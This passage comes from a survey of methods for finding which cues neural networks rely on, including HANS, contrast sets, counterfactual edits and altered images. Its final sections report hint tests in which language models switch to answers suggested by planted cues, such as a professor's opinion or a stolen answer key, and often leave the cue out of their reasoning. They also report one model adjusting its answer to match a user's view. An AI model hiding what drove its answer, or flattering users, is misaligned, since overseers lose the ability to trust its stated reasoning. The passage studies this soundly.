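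Overlap seems to have pushed this model strongly towards "entailment", while some grammatical features pushed it away. Its failure on swaps probably doesn't mean it lacked information about subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues cite other research in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Similarly, the texture-biased CNNs still contained information about shape.

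### The same training, a hundred times

These figures come from a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies on MNLI. All started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial values of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but from 5% to 55% on the overlap items where the heuristic is wrong.

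| Overlap items where the heuristic is wrong | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The original BERT's 39% on conjunctions was fairly typical, but its 0% on swaps was at the bottom of the range, so that score was partly due to chance in that run. No copy got more than 4% of the passives right, so chance doesn't explain the original's failure on them.

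A HANS score thus describes only one trained copy, and a claim about BERT or MNLI requires testing many copies. The copies also seem to differ by more than noise around one shared solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 copies, in which those that did well on the overlap items and those that did badly lay in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

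This variation makes it hard to judge proposed remedies. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training averaged 9.5% on the overlap items where the heuristic is wrong, with a spread of 9.8 percentage points. A method that looks for misleading cues and discourages the model from using them raised the average to 54.3% over three runs, with a spread of 18.9 points. Three simpler methods reached about 40% in one run each. The first method may well be better, but with so few runs, part of the gap could be due to chance.

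### Repairing a failure with a few examples

A model may fail a challenge set because it cannot learn the distinction the set tests, or because its training data never required it to. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed telling these apart by training the model further on a small number of challenge examples, then testing it on new challenge examples and on the original test set. If it does well on both, the weakness was probably in the training data. If neither score changes, they suspect a limitation of the model. If the original score falls, the challenge set may conflict with the original data, for instance because its labels follow a peculiar pattern.

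"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" further trained models on small numbers of examples from an older group of challenge sets, made by altering MNLI pairs. One set added "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, which reduces its overlap with the premise without changing the right answer. Training on 100 of these examples, fewer than 0.03% of the number in MNLI, closed more than 90% of the gap between the ESIM model's original score and its challenge score. But on a set with misspelled words, further training closed little of the gap.

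Challenge sets built from templates can be misleading, as one about numbers showed. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these were labeled "neutral".

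Quick repair is also ambiguous when the original score doesn't drop. ESIM may have learned to rely less on overlap, or just to ignore the phrase "and true is true". As with retraining on altered images, we can't tell from the repaired model which rule the original one used.

McCoy and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they added 30,000 new pairs, generated from the same 30 templates as HANS, to the MNLI training data. Most models then did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had just memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out and tested the models on those.

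In one of these tests, BERT's accuracy on swaps rose from 0% to 100%, although the added data contained no swaps. But its accuracy fell from 98% to 20% on premises like "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager", which does entail "The judges saw the athlete", and from 100% to 3% on clauses after words like "because". BERT seems to have partly learned from the added pairs to answer "non-entailment" to unfamiliar templates, which is correct for swaps but wrong for the other two types.

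Some of what BERT learned from the added pairs was general enough to improve its performance on a separate set of sentences, which compared two things and used different vocabulary, though the improvement was much larger on short sentences than on long ones.

### Newer language models and possible contamination

BERT and ESIM are old, and current language models can attempt HANS from a prompt without training on MNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several models this way, with three MNLI pairs as examples in the prompts. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy where the heuristic is right, then accuracy where it is wrong.

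| Model and prompt | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 86% | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 58% | 67% / 41% | 62% / 54% | 78% / 35% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 58% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| ChatGLM3 6B, three examples | 36% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

ChatGLM3 probably wasn't using the overlap heuristic, even though its scores on HANS are exactly what the heuristic predicts. The MNLI pairs were balanced across three labels, so a model that always answered "entailment" would get 33% of them right, and ChatGLM3 got 36%. Llama 2's scores are better evidence of the heuristic, because its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed well above 33%. Three examples changed Llama 2's behaviour on HANS almost completely, so the heuristic was not a fixed property of the model.

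GPT-4 averaged about 90% across the six groups of items, between the averages for the online workers and the linguists. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the harder constituent items from 80% to 94% but lowered it on the harder subsequence items from 74% to 61%. *Mind meets machine* (2023) had earlier reported a score of 100% for GPT-4 on HANS. That result is much less informative because, as the paper acknowledges, it used only non-entailment items, so a model that always answered "non-entailment" would have got the same score.

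GPT-4's developers may also have included HANS in its training data by accident, since the dataset, its labels and the code that generates it have been public since 2019. If so, a high score could reflect memorisation. GPT-4's uneven results suggest that it had not memorised all the answers, but it may still have learned some of the templates.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models and searched directly for contamination, looking for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both the test items and the training data. They found little or no overlap with HANS in their own data, but this does not show whether other companies' training data overlapped with it. The method can also miss HANS sentences with fewer than eight tokens, and it would not detect new sentences made from the same templates.

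Madaan and colleagues also tested released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with a few. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) had reported the same pattern in an earlier model of similar size, whose accuracy rose from 52% to 73%. Madaan and colleagues drew their examples from each test's own data, unlike the MNLI examples that had made Llama 2 worse. Examples from HANS probably work as a small inoculation, by showing the model that sentences with the same words can have different labels.

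Contamination is much less likely to explain low scores than high ones. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both models then scored 92–93% on ordinary MNLI pairs and over 99% on HANS pairs where the answer is entailment. On HANS pairs where the answer is non-entailment, they scored 39.2% and 45.1%. This was better than BERT, which had averaged about 15% on the same items over its 100 runs, but more than half of the time the newer models still gave the answer that the heuristics predict.

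Gao and colleagues then tried to correct this by including in the training a written statement of which principle the model should follow and which it should avoid. Accuracy on the non-entailment items rose only to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen. Both models are small and date from 2024, and none of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. A high score from one of those leading models would be more convincing on newly written templates than on HANS itself.

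## Minimal edits to real examples

The sentences in HANS come from templates, and a model may process them differently from ordinary text. To stay closer to ordinary data, researchers can change one property of a real example and compare the network's outputs for the two versions.

If an edit changes the right answer but the network's output stays the same, the network has missed a cue or given it too little weight. The network relies on a cue that is irrelevant to the task if its output changes even though the right answer hasn't.

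### Measuring an effect on four reviews

The effect of a cue is the average difference in output between edited and original inputs:

Effect = (1/N) × Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is an original input, xᵢ′ is its edited version, f is the network's output and N is the number of pairs. The edits must all change the cue in the same direction, or the differences may cancel out.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive. The four invented reviews in the table are all negative. One edit replaces "horror film" with "romance", which should make no difference, and the other makes the review positive.

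| Original review | Original output | Output with "romance" | Edit that makes it positive | Output after that edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull horror film. | .10 | .20 | A gripping horror film. | .90 |
| This horror film bored me. | .20 | .40 | This horror film thrilled me. | .80 |
| A horror film with no scares. | .30 | .70 | A horror film with real scares. | .80 |
| I left this horror film early. | .20 | .30 | I saw this horror film twice. | .30 |

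Making the reviews positive has an average effect of (.80 + .60 + .50 + .10)/4, or .50. Despite this average, the classifier fails on the fourth review, where the effect is only .10. It still labels that review negative, even though people rarely see a film twice if they think it is bad.

The average effect of genre is (.10 + .20 + .40 + .10)/4, or .20. But the edit to the third review changed the right answer as well as the genre, because "a romance with no scares" is hardly a criticism. Without that review, the average effect falls to .13.

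The average can also be zero for a cue that matters, for example if "romance" raises half of the outputs by .20 and lowers the other half by .20. An alternative is to report how often the answer changes in either direction. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) did this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* for a network that detects objects in photographs. When they hid the people in photographs that also contained a tennis racket, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time.

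On unedited photographs, the network was right about rackets 86.6% of the time when a person was present and 41.2% of the time when nobody was. This gap is weaker evidence that the network relies on people than a comparison of each photograph with its edited version, because photographs without people may differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known collection of edits that change the right answer. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example. Language researchers, usually the creators of the original dataset, wrote the edits by hand. They did not check models' answers while editing, because that would have tailored the test to the weaknesses of particular models. Most edits took one to three minutes.

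Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the best available for each. The table gives the models' scores, and the accuracy measure differs between datasets. Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

| Dataset | Task | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
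| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Say which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Find the word that a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judge whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
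| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Use common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every score fell, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples someone else had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Greater difficulty could therefore explain a good part of the model's 15-point fall on Quoref but little of the falls on the other three.

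A model can respond to the edits and still have low consistency, because it must get several answers right. IMDb has one edit per review, so if errors on the two versions were independent, consistency would be about 79% (.938 × .842). The actual figure is 77.8%. A model that did not respond to the edits would score 0%, so this one responded to most of them.

The UD English edits change which word a phrase belongs to. The last phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser would get both versions right about 30% of the time if its errors on them were unrelated, but it got both right only 17.3% of the time. If each sentence has two plausible answers, the parser's scores imply that it gave the same answer to both versions about three-quarters of the time. Gardner and colleagues similarly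 conclude that it mostly followed a fixed preference for one of the words before "with" and ignored the words after it.

Contrast sets are less useful for showing which cue a model missed. In one IMDb edit, "promising" became "perfect", "copious" gags became "hilarious", and a failure to connect with the audience became a deep connection. If a model still classifies the review as negative, it has missed all of these changes or given them too little weight. If it switches to positive, any of them could be responsible.

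Questions in DROP about which event came first usually mention the events in the same order as the passage, so a model can do well by following that order. The model scored 47.3 when the researchers rearranged the events and 67.5 when they added a reasoning step. Added steps test a harder skill rather than reliance on a misleading cue. The overall fall on DROP combines both effects, so it helps to sort the edits by type.

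Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets cannot confirm that a model uses a right rule, even though they can reveal a wrong one, because nobody can write every possible edit. They tested models from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current language models.

### Training on revised reviews

Edited examples can also serve as training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews did worse on the other set, while classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

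Such pairs should discourage a classifier from using irrelevant cues. If a negative review of a horror film is paired with a positive version, the word "horror" appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict either one.

Unfortunately, every other phrase that the editor leaves alone also appears with both labels. Suppose a review reads "A dull film, and I left early", and the editor changes only "dull" to "gripping". "I left early" is a valid sign of a bad review, but it now appears in a good one too. In 2022 Joshi and He found that training on revised data often improves performance on new kinds of text less than researchers had hoped. They attributed this partly to a lack of variety in the edits, which can lead a model to depend on the cues that editors changed and neglect other valid ones.

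### Checking estimated effects

Writing edits by hand is slow, so many researchers try to estimate a cue's effect without them, for example by comparing reviews that already differ in that cue. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, can be used to check such estimates. It contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change what the review conveys about one aspect, such as the food or the service. Researchers can run a model on both versions, measure how its output changes, and compare this with the change that an estimation method predicts.

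In the example of the four film reviews, a method that estimated the effect of genre as .05 would be wrong by .08, because the effect across the three valid edits was .13. A method can also get the average right but be wrong about every review. CEBaB exposes such errors by comparing estimates with real edits one review at a time, but the comparison can only be as reliable as the edits. If an editor makes the food sound worse and the whole review angrier, the measured effect of food includes the effect of the angrier tone.

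### Artefacts that a model could use

An artefact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that helps to predict the labels. Gardner and colleagues note that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI, but often appear in contradiction examples.

Researchers measure such artefacts with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that receives the hypothesis without the premise and so should do no better than chance. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues found that such a classifier labelled about two-thirds of SNLI examples correctly, around twice as many as guessing would.

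This shows that the hypotheses contain usable clues, but not that an ordinary model uses them. The baseline is a separate classifier trained only on hypotheses, and a model that receives both sentences may rely more on the premise than on the hypothesis. Hooker and colleagues' retrained image networks have the same limitation.

In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypotheses and edited the premises in a set of 600 examples to test whether a RoBERTa model would move away from the answer that the hypothesis alone suggests. The model responded to the edited premises, even though its training data contained strong artefacts.

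This refutes the claim that such models ignore the premise, but it does not show how much the artefacts affect them. A model could use the premise and still lean towards "contradiction" whenever the word "cat" appears. A researcher could measure this effect by replacing "cat" with "dog" in both sentences, which does not change the correct answer, and calculating the average change in the output.

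### Counting legs on altered animals

Edited pictures can put visual evidence in conflict with what a model has learned about familiar objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 well-known animals and add one leg to each. After checking the pictures by hand, they kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs.

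The models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, but counted the legs on the altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. About 94% of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking at a picture for two seconds.

Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids of repeated patterns. Average accuracy was 17.05% across the seven tasks, and 11.4% without the illusions. The illusion task raises the average because it used yes-or-no questions and mixed original with altered versions, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score about 50%.

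A follow-up request to double-check the answer raised the models' average accuracy by just 2.70 points, and an instruction to rely only on what was visible raised it by just 1.87.

The models seem to recall the usual number of legs instead of counting them. However, every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model that counts but misses a leg would also give the usual number. The models probably don't undercount in general, since they scored perfectly on unaltered pictures, but the extra leg may be harder to pick out than the others.

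A further experiment suggests that recall is only part of the problem. Vo and colleagues gave two models a pair of labelled examples and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. The other model, o4-mini, gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3%, so most of its answers were now wrong in some other way.

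Some vision-language models fail less often. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model whose training included counting, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals. Training can also reduce the failure. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two versions of Qwen2.5-VL improved from 0% on these animals to between 22% and 35% after training on simple drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs. They improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects, so they had mostly learned something about legs rather than a general habit of checking the picture.

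### Altered images and newer models

Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which averaged 30.7% across the seven tasks. It scored 85% on chess pieces but still only 4.8% on animals. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects published scores, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on what appears to be the same benchmark. The listing is second-hand and includes no details of how the model was tested, but it suggests that the best models of 2026 may no longer score around 17%.

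For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images. Each pair has an ordinary version and one in which some part appears an unusual number of times, such as a car with six wheels or a giraffe with five heads. They tested 16 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and several Qwen and Gemma models, on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
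|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25 answers) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The models chose the usual number on 39.1% of altered images and another wrong number on 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of their errors, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give a third. Many edits change the count by more than one, so simple undercounting explains less here than for the animals with one extra leg. The models gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing (64–67%) than when there were extra parts (22–36%).

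Average accuracy is far higher than the 2.12% on animals with an extra leg, but the gap does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the questions, objects and edits differ and a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. This raised average accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Reasoning was switched off in the main test, so it did not measure the newest models at their best. Allowing four of the models to reason at length before answering raised their average accuracy on the altered images by only 3.8 points, which suggests that reasoning alone would not have closed the gap for them.

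The researchers replaced names such as "parrot" in the questions with general words such as "animal" to find out what prompts the usual answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models did not need the name to recall the number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. This suggests that recognising the object contributes to the error, though the blur also draws attention to the relevant parts.

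### When an edit is invalid

An edit measures the effect of a cue only if nothing else that matters changes with it. The edit to "a horror film with no scares" also changed the right answer, and the edit to the IMDb review changed several cues at once, so neither met this condition. One safeguard is to edit the same cue in several ways. If "romance", "comedy" and "western" all raise the output when they replace "horror film", the increase is less likely to be due to a quirk in the meaning of one word.

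An unnatural input raises a different problem, because the network's answer may come from a rule that works well on natural ones. Suppose a model's visual evidence distinguishes four legs from five with 95% accuracy, and one dog in 100,000 has five legs. When the evidence points to five, the dog has only about a one in 5,000 chance of having five legs, because mistaken evidence is far more common than five-legged dogs. "Four" is therefore the best answer for ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg probably belongs to another dog.

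This defence is weaker once someone warns the model that the images may be altered. If half of the dogs have five legs, the same visual evidence makes "five" 95% likely to be right. A model that weighed its evidence sensibly should change many answers after a warning, but the models Alzahrani and colleagues tested changed few. Either the models' visual evidence is poor or they give it too little weight.

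Editing can also introduce a new cue. Plumb and colleagues hid people behind grey boxes, and a network may react to the box instead of the missing person. The risk is greater if the network is trained on the edited images. If every grey box appears in a photograph with a racket, the network can learn to treat a box as evidence of a racket. Plumb and colleagues therefore tried to add equal numbers of edited images with and without the object, so that a box would not predict whether the object was present.

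Traces of editing may also weaken the evidence for one of Vo and colleagues' explanations for the miscounting. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small vision-language model's image network. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, while the full model was right about half the time. They conclude that the image network detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. But an image generator had added the fifth leg in a separate step, and the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of that step instead of the number of legs.

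A sham edit, which makes the same kind of change but leaves the cue in place, would help to settle both cases. For example, researchers could cover an equal area of background with a grey box, or have the image generator redraw one of a dog's four legs. If the box on the background changed 20% of the answers about rackets, researchers could safely attribute at most about 43 of the 63 percentage points to the missing people.

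## Prompt edits that show what a language model relied on

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare that reasoning with the effect of a prompt edit on the answer. In the most common test, they add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes, and look for the hint in the reasoning. Other researchers start from an odd response in an ordinary conversation and edit the prompt until they find what caused it.

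### Planted hints and the correction for chance

The hint test usually uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask each question once without a hint and once with a hint toward a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint may have caused the change.

The switch may also be due to chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model's first answers to 100 questions all differ from the option that the hint will name. With the hint, 30 answers switch to that option. When the researchers ask all 100 questions again without the hint, 5 answers switch to that option anyway. The hint therefore accounts for about 25 of the 30 switches.

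The correction also changes the estimate of how often a model mentions a hint that it used. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the uncorrected rate is 33%. If all 10 are among the 25 real effects, the corrected rate is 40%.

This method corrects totals but can't show which 5 switches happened by chance. To judge individual questions, researchers have to sample each one repeatedly. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask each question 10 times with the cue and 10 times without it. They count the cue as decisive if it raises the share of answers that agree with it by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes that share by at most 15 points. They leave out the questions in between.

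### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but the models never mentioned these features in their chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering).

In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

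Both models date from early 2025. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to the hinted answer and, when they did, how often their reasoning attributed the answer to the hint. Young measured this attribution in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

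| What the hint claims | Switches | Credited, by Claude's judgement | Credited, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

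The professor's opinion has the highest rate under keyword matching and the second-lowest under a judge that checks whether the argument depends on the hint. Reasoning can repeat what the professor believes and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which satisfies the keyword match but not the judge. The rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each method defines them.

Young ran each question only once without a hint and did not correct for chance. The models were set to minimise randomness, but any added text can still change a close decision. When Young moved the target answer to position A without adding a hint in words, the models switched to it 186 times, which gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If chance produced 186 switches for every kind of hint, it would account for 6% of the switches after the stolen answer but 29% of those after the supposed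 earlier answer. If the models credited the hint in none of these chance cases, excluding them would raise the rate for the supposed earlier answer from 35.5% to about 50%. This is only an illustration, because position A may have had a real effect. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to each question would give a better estimate.

With Claude as the judge, the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judge used a broader criterion. The difference between the two studies is therefore not evidence that reasoning models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

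Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the hint in what they show the user. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions a hint. Checking how often final answers leave out other decisive points would show whether models treat hints differently.

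### Does silence make the reasoning unfaithful?

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to call a chain of thought unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt. A chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and it can do so without being false.

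They tested three small models with three kinds of hint. The usual test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful in every condition. They then sampled many chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. With 16 chains, this probability approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B when the hint was the professor's opinion. They take this as a sign that chains often leave out the hint because they are incomplete.

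This argument is weak because the probability rises with k for any hint that the model sometimes mentions. If each chain mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one mention) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = .10 and k = 16, the probability of at least one mention is 81%, even though nine chains in ten leave out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves for the other two kinds of hint stayed nearly flat in these models, and they think random mentions would not explain this. But a lower starting rate is enough to explain it, since with p = .001 the probability after 16 chains is only 1.6%.

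Better evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose the model assigns the hinted answer a probability of .10 given the original question and its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to .30, so the direct effect is .20. Using the original question with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from .10 to .50, so the indirect effect is .40.

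When the hint was the professor's opinion, the average indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning did not mention the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer. In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect was negative for hints in the metadata, so the reasoning reduced the hint's influence.

But an indirect effect doesn't show that the reasoning accurately explains the answer. If a professor's opinion leads a model to construct a bad argument for B, and the argument then makes B more likely, the indirect effect will be large. Someone who reads the argument will still think the model chose B on its merits. Reasoning that doesn't mention the opinion may still have affected the answer, but the omission is good evidence that the reasoning would mislead someone checking for improper influence. Zaman and Srivastava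 accept that the hint test is useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence.

The model they used to judge mentions was also unreliable, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling the reasoning from different points to find where a hint takes effect. If the hinted answer becomes much more common after one sentence, the effect is local. If it becomes slightly more common with each sentence, the hint may act as a small bias that builds up without producing an obviously bad step.

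A model's reasoning fails more clearly when it gives the wrong reason for an answer than when it omits the real one. Karvonen and colleagues found an example without planting a hint. A prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Picking two shows at random would include it about as often, so popularity seems to have mattered little.

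### Training models to report cues

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that reveals what their answers depend on. A second model reads a question with a planted cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence accurately and learns from the rewritten version, which discourages it from hiding the cue's influence but not from using the cue.

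They scored the simulator with the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers it detects × share of other answers it recognises as unaffected)

Accuracy would be misleading here. The training cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to one set of questions, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 65% of the time. Its G-mean would be 0, because it would detect none of the answers that the cues changed.

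Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points with planted cues. On one dataset, the simulator detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it was not. After training, the model argued that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it was not wrong.

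They also trained models on more ordinary questions without planted cues. Another model wrote related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator had to predict the answers. The gain was only 2 points. It can't be compared directly with the larger gain, because it is measured in accuracy and the simulator was often already right about three-quarters of the time, but the result is still weak. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved about as much for a simulator that saw only the answers, so the reasoning had not become more informative.

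Training also helped much less when a cue counted against an answer than when it favoured one. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and ordinary questions. The models seem to have learned to report a familiar kind of cue more than to report whatever influenced them.

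### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Planted hints test only cues that researchers have already thought of. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find unexpected behaviour and its causes in more natural prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.

CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each prompt. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and flags any odd behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and this question stays the same so that every measurement is of the same behaviour. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and CHIVE samples new responses after each one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

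In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained this calculation:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down, so with inputs of 10 and 2 the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the range as if the input called "max" were its upper limit. When the agent changed only the input names, to "a" and "b", just 1 of 30 responses contained this error. The next table shows the effect of other edits.

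| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Names changed to "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Names changed to "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rest of the program removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each input does | 73% |
| User asks for bugs | 43% |

The error clearly depends on the names "max" and "min" and not on the rest of the program. We can't divide it between the two names, because replacing "max" alone removes 70 percentage points of error, replacing "min" alone removes 80, and replacing both removes only 84.

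The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. The agent rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug, because Gemma still makes many errors when the user asks for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, a large effect that the agent plays down. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the explanations as ground truth, and evaluate other methods using only the measured effects of edits.

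### Labels and filters

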